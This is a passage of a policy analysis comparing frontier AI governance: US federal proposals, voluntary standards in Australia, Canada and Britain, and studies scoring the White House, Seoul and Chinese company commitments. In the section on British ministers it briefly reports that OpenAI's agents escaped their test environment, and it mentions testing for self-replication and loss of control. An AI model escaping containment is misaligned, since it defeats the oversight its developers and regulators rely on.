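The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises OpenAI's proposal as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy the main rules from California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then override the states. CAISI would become the government's main evaluator of frontier models. The plan would make a company's safety framework enforceable nationwide, but companies would still choose most of their own limits if Congress copied the state laws closely.

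Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) goes further, calling for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release and a debate about banning the most dangerous capabilities. A statute requiring such tests could replace an unpublished procedure with one that companies can read and challenge. It would not cover models that companies use only internally unless Congress defined "release" broadly or required earlier testing.

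*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes to address that gap by stationing independent examiners inside the companies, as at large banks and nuclear plants. NIST, the national laboratories and security agencies would have six months to publish a common scale of hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with specific safeguards required at each level. This proposal comes closest of these to supplying the missing pass marks, but six months is very little time to agree on how much uplift is unacceptable.

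Several bills are also under discussion. Conner describes the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts at some of the necessary rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have drafted a Great American AI Act. Conner would let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, provided the government discloses the decision, courts can review it, and perhaps Congress can overturn it. The government could still act within hours, as it did in June, but would have to defend its reasons afterwards.

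None of this is close to becoming law. Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of the House's own AI task force. Even if a bill passed, it might not cover models that anyone can download. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that recent rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating them.

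## What happens where a standard stays voluntary

Governments often publish a voluntary standard as a first step towards a law. Australia and Canada did this for AI and then dropped their planned laws. Britain's government announced a law on the most powerful AI models in 2024, but Parliament has not passed one. Studies of similar voluntary promises, mostly by American companies, have found public evidence that companies keep about half of them.

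### Australia's ten guardrails

On 5 September 2024 the Australian government published the Voluntary AI Safety Standard and a separate proposals paper. The standard set out ten "guardrails" that any organisation could adopt immediately, such as testing models, keeping people in control of them and keeping records that outsiders can check. In the proposals paper, the government asked whether to make ten guardrails compulsory for AI in high-risk settings and for general-purpose models.

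The first nine guardrails were the same in the voluntary standard and the mandatory proposal, so companies could prepare for the law by following the standard. The tenth voluntary guardrail was to consult the people a system affects, while the tenth mandatory one was to carry out a conformity assessment. The law would therefore mainly have added a duty to prove compliance.

At the launch, the industry minister, Ed Husic, cited the Responsible AI Index 2024, a survey of 413 executives. It found that 78% of businesses believed they were using AI safely and responsibly, but only 29% were right. Businesses had adopted an average of 12 of 38 recommended practices. The survey came before the standard, so it cannot show the standard's effect, but it suggests that companies are poor judges of their own compliance and that proof is necessary.

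Husic lost his post after the May 2025 election. In August the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing the mandatory guardrails until reviews had found gaps in existing law. It thought that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy over ten years and that AI-specific rules could put this at risk. In October the government's National AI Centre condensed the ten voluntary guardrails into six practices.

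The National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 left out the mandatory guardrails. The government reasoned that existing laws, such as those on consumer protection and privacy, could handle most of the risks, and regulators could deal with any gaps. It also promised A$29.9 million for an AI Safety Institute to test systems and advise those regulators. The guardrails do not appear to have become law since.

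Dropping the mandatory guardrails made the most difference for general-purpose models. The first version of the voluntary standard was mainly for organisations that use AI, whereas the guardrails would also have applied to the companies that develop these models.

### Canada's code and the lapsed bill

In June 2022, before Canada had a voluntary AI code, the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten privacy law. The act would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems, with fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue for the worst offences. Critics objected that the act left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations, and the government proposed extensive amendments in late 2023.

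Meanwhile, ChatGPT had made the subject more urgent. On 27 September 2023 the government published a voluntary code for advanced generative AI. It set out measures that companies should apply "in advance of binding regulation" under the act. BlackBerry, Cohere and Telus were among the first to sign. Tobi Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, publicly refused, arguing that Canada needed more builders rather than more referees.

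The bill was still in committee on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and all unfinished government bills. Parliament never voted to reject the AI act. In March the government published a guide to help managers of AI systems apply the voluntary code. After the April election, Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the country would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation, and he did not plan to bring back the old bill unchanged. No replacement for its AI provisions appears to have become law.

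The code, which was meant to be temporary, therefore remained in place without the act it was meant to prepare for. It has no public procedure for checking whether signatories comply, so outsiders know little about what most of them did.

### Voluntary testing in the United Kingdom

British policy has relied less on a written standard than on companies letting the government test their models. Leading developers agreed to this at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. According to Computer Weekly, the Commons science committee was concerned by May 2024 about reports that the government's institute could not get some models before release. In a statement published by Wired-Gov, the committee asked the next government to name any developer that did not submit its models.

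Gilbert + Tobin's *Will UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* quotes the Conservative government's conditions for legislating. Existing measures had to be inadequate, ministers had to doubt that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively, and existing legal powers had to be insufficient. None of these conditions had a measurable threshold or a review date, so ministers could always argue that they had not been met. The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but has not passed them.

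On 18 November 2026, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the AI Security Institute's work in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) but pointed out that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation, the committee said, does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or hear about incidents, or that anyone will act if the institute considers a model unsafe and the company disagrees.

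The committee listed ten gaps. Other governments have passed laws that address at least six of them, though some of these laws are narrow or not yet in effect.

| Gap in the United Kingdom | A binding rule elsewhere |
|---|---|
| No statutory power to get access to models | The EU's AI Office can require access |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Illinois requires annual audits from 2028 |
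| Too little control over internal use and containment | California requires large developers to explain how they manage internal risks |
| No duty to report incidents | California gives developers 15 days, and New York will give them 72 hours |
| No power to restrict or stop a release | The AI Office can have a model taken off the EU market |
| Too little protection for whistleblowers | California protects employees who report violations |

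The first gap the committee identified is harder to fill. The committee wants the government to define which harms and risks are acceptable, but none of the laws in the table sets a score at which a model is too dangerous to release.

Britain's access to models also depends on the US government. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the British institute before release, but reversed this in October 2026, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Under a voluntary arrangement, a company can follow such a request. A British law could require the company to provide a model, but it might then have to choose between a British order and an American request.

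### Why British ministers have not legislated

Parliament had been pressing the government for months. After OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July, the chair of the science committee wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, asking whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). Narayan (2026) wrote to the chair of the business committee on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called the existing law "patchy and confused" and objected that large developers could pass liability on to the smaller organisations that use their systems.

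Prime Minister Andy Burnham took the risks seriously but did not announce a law on frontier AI. On 30 November he told senior MPs that the AI Security Institute believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though it was highly uncertain. He added that some people in the AI laboratories had told him intervention was needed, according to the transcript that committee chair Byrne (2026) published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

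The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails that Burnham wants international agreement on: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public. For now, he has asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing. The institute is due to publish details of new international standards for the G20 to discuss, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027.

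A binding duty can be much more precise. A separate cyber security bill would require providers of essential services and data centres to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government's announcement does not mention a similar duty for a developer whose model carried out such an attack.

Six days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued against a domestic law. He said Britain could not slow down the most advanced AI by itself, according to *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026). *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he also rejected mandatory outside testing before release. Britain depends on American systems, and he did not want rules that would make them harder to get.

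The business committee accepts that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. The disagreement is about how much influence Britain still has over them. The EU applies its rules to foreign companies that sell models there, and most of the leading American developers signed its code of practice. Britain is a smaller market, so a company's threat to stay away is more credible. But this argument is weaker for some of the ten gaps. For example, Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and protecting its employees if they report a danger would not stop anyone in Britain from using a foreign model.

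### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

The most detailed study of whether companies keep voluntary AI promises covers the eight commitments that the Biden White House obtained in 2023. Seven companies signed that July, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The commitments included testing for weapons risks and for models' ability to copy themselves, and protecting model weights. They were meant to last until regulations on the same issues came into force.

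In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies. A company got a point only if its own public documents through the end of 2024 showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team settled disagreements.

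The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 24. Apple was last with four. Cohere, which had also signed Canada's code, scored 43%.

Results for individual promises varied much more:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
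| Join a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
| Test for all the risks named in the commitment | 2 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic had public evidence of testing for every named risk. The protection of model weights was the worst of the eight commitments, with an average of 17% and no points at all for 11 companies. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but 17% fits its description of the companies' scores.)

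A company that scored zero may still have acted. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and they have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. A company with an excellent but confidential programme for detecting disloyal employees would get no point. A company that published a policy and then ignored it could still get one.

The wording of the promises also made them hard to score. The two researchers initially agreed on 76% of the scores, but two people choosing yes or no at random would agree about half the time. When a promise was vague, Wang and colleagues gave credit for reasonable steps. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected.

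Wang and colleagues also describe an earlier review in which MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done. Six replied. The magazine found more progress on testing and watermarking than on sharing information. Asking the companies could have revealed unpublished work, but the review relied on their brief accounts of their own actions.

### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments were more specific. Sixteen companies signed them at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. The framework had to define the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that point.

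By March 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories (60%) had published frameworks, according to a count by METR. The promise to publish had a deadline, and anyone could check whether a signatory had kept it.

The contents of the frameworks were much weaker. The 2025 study that found vague risk limits in these frameworks graded all 12 against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have reached only 52%. The criteria go beyond what the companies promised in Seoul, so a low score does not always mean a broken promise. The study graded only the documents, so it could not show whether a company followed its framework or had better unpublished procedures.

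Companies and critics can also disagree about whether a promise had a deadline. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The companies that signed had promised to be open about their safety work but had set no deadline for publishing test results after a release.

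### The Chinese industry commitments

Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei, endorsed AI Safety Commitments on 24 December 2024. The AI Industry Alliance, which works closely with the think tank CAICT, organised the commitments. According to Concordia AI, the companies promised to fund safety teams, test their models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, be more open to outside oversight and do research on frontier safety. The Seoul commitments put more emphasis than the Chinese ones on defining dangerous levels of risk.

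CAICT asked the companies to send details by 15 March 2025, including how they had organised their safety teams and which data they used for testing. This was more follow-up than the White House arranged in 2023. But CAICT was collecting good practices, not grading companies, and no public study appears to have scored the 17 signatories.

The best available evidence is much thinner. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the organisers reissued the commitments in July 2025 with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but DeepSeek did not sign this time. A company can leave a voluntary arrangement without breaking any rule or giving a reason. The article also concludes that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. It gives no scoring method, but the conclusion fits METR's count, which included no Chinese company.

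### Did specific or public promises work better?

Companies scored better on promises they carried out in public, partly because of how researchers measured them. Every company in the White House study had described what its models could do, which also advertises them. Few had described how they protected their model weights, and such a description could help a thief. Because the study used only public documents, it could not show whether a company that disclosed little was keeping its protections secret or neglecting them.

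Specific wording helped less consistently. Among the eight companies whose models generated audio or images, the average score for watermarking and recording the origin of content was 84%. Most of these companies helped run a group that had developed a technical standard for doing this. The promise to reward outsiders for finding flaws was also specific and easy to advertise, but its average score was only 34%, and eight companies showed no evidence of keeping it.

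Specific wording did make failures easier to see. The Seoul commitments set a deadline for a framework, so anyone can count the signatories that missed it. A commitment to "advancing privacy" is too vague for anyone to show that a company has failed at it. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that each commitment include a goal and the evidence that would show it has been met, and that companies report on their progress, for example after six months. The 2026 White House accord does not require companies to publish what their auditors find.

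The kind of company may affect compliance as much as the standard's wording. In the White House study, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The members were also among the largest developers and had more staff to write reports, so membership may not explain the difference. None of these studies shows how companies would have behaved if they had signed nothing.

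### Do voluntary standards delay laws or prepare them?

Voluntary standards can delay a law by making a problem look solved. Ministers can announce the standard and point to the companies that signed it, and companies can argue that a law would require what they already do. Britain is the closest example. Its government made doubts about voluntary measures one of its conditions for legislating, and a law could have damaged its AI safety institute's good relations with developers.

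Australia and Canada fit this explanation less well. Canada's bill was 15 months older than its code and failed because the parliamentary session ended. Australian officials cited existing laws and the economic benefits of AI, and did not argue that the voluntary standard had worked. Both governments might well have dropped their plans even without a voluntary text, though having one probably made it easier.

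The opposite view is that voluntary texts give lawmakers tested wording and companies time to prepare. Britain's code for household devices eventually became law in this way. The Seoul commitments also helped spread the safety frameworks that California and the EU's code of practice later relied on.

However, preparation can be wasted. Australia had compulsory wording ready for nine guardrails that companies could already follow, and Canada had a bill in committee, but neither became binding. Delay can also weaken a standard. Australia's ten guardrails became six practices, DeepSeek did not sign the second version of the Chinese commitments, and TC260's document lost its clause on deception, self-replication and weapons before it became a national standard.

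A government could make a voluntary standard more likely to lead to a law by deciding in advance what would count as failure. For example, Britain could commit to introducing a bill on access if any leading developer released a model without giving the institute a set number of weeks to test it. Developers would then have a reason to cooperate, and ministers would find it harder to keep postponing the decision.
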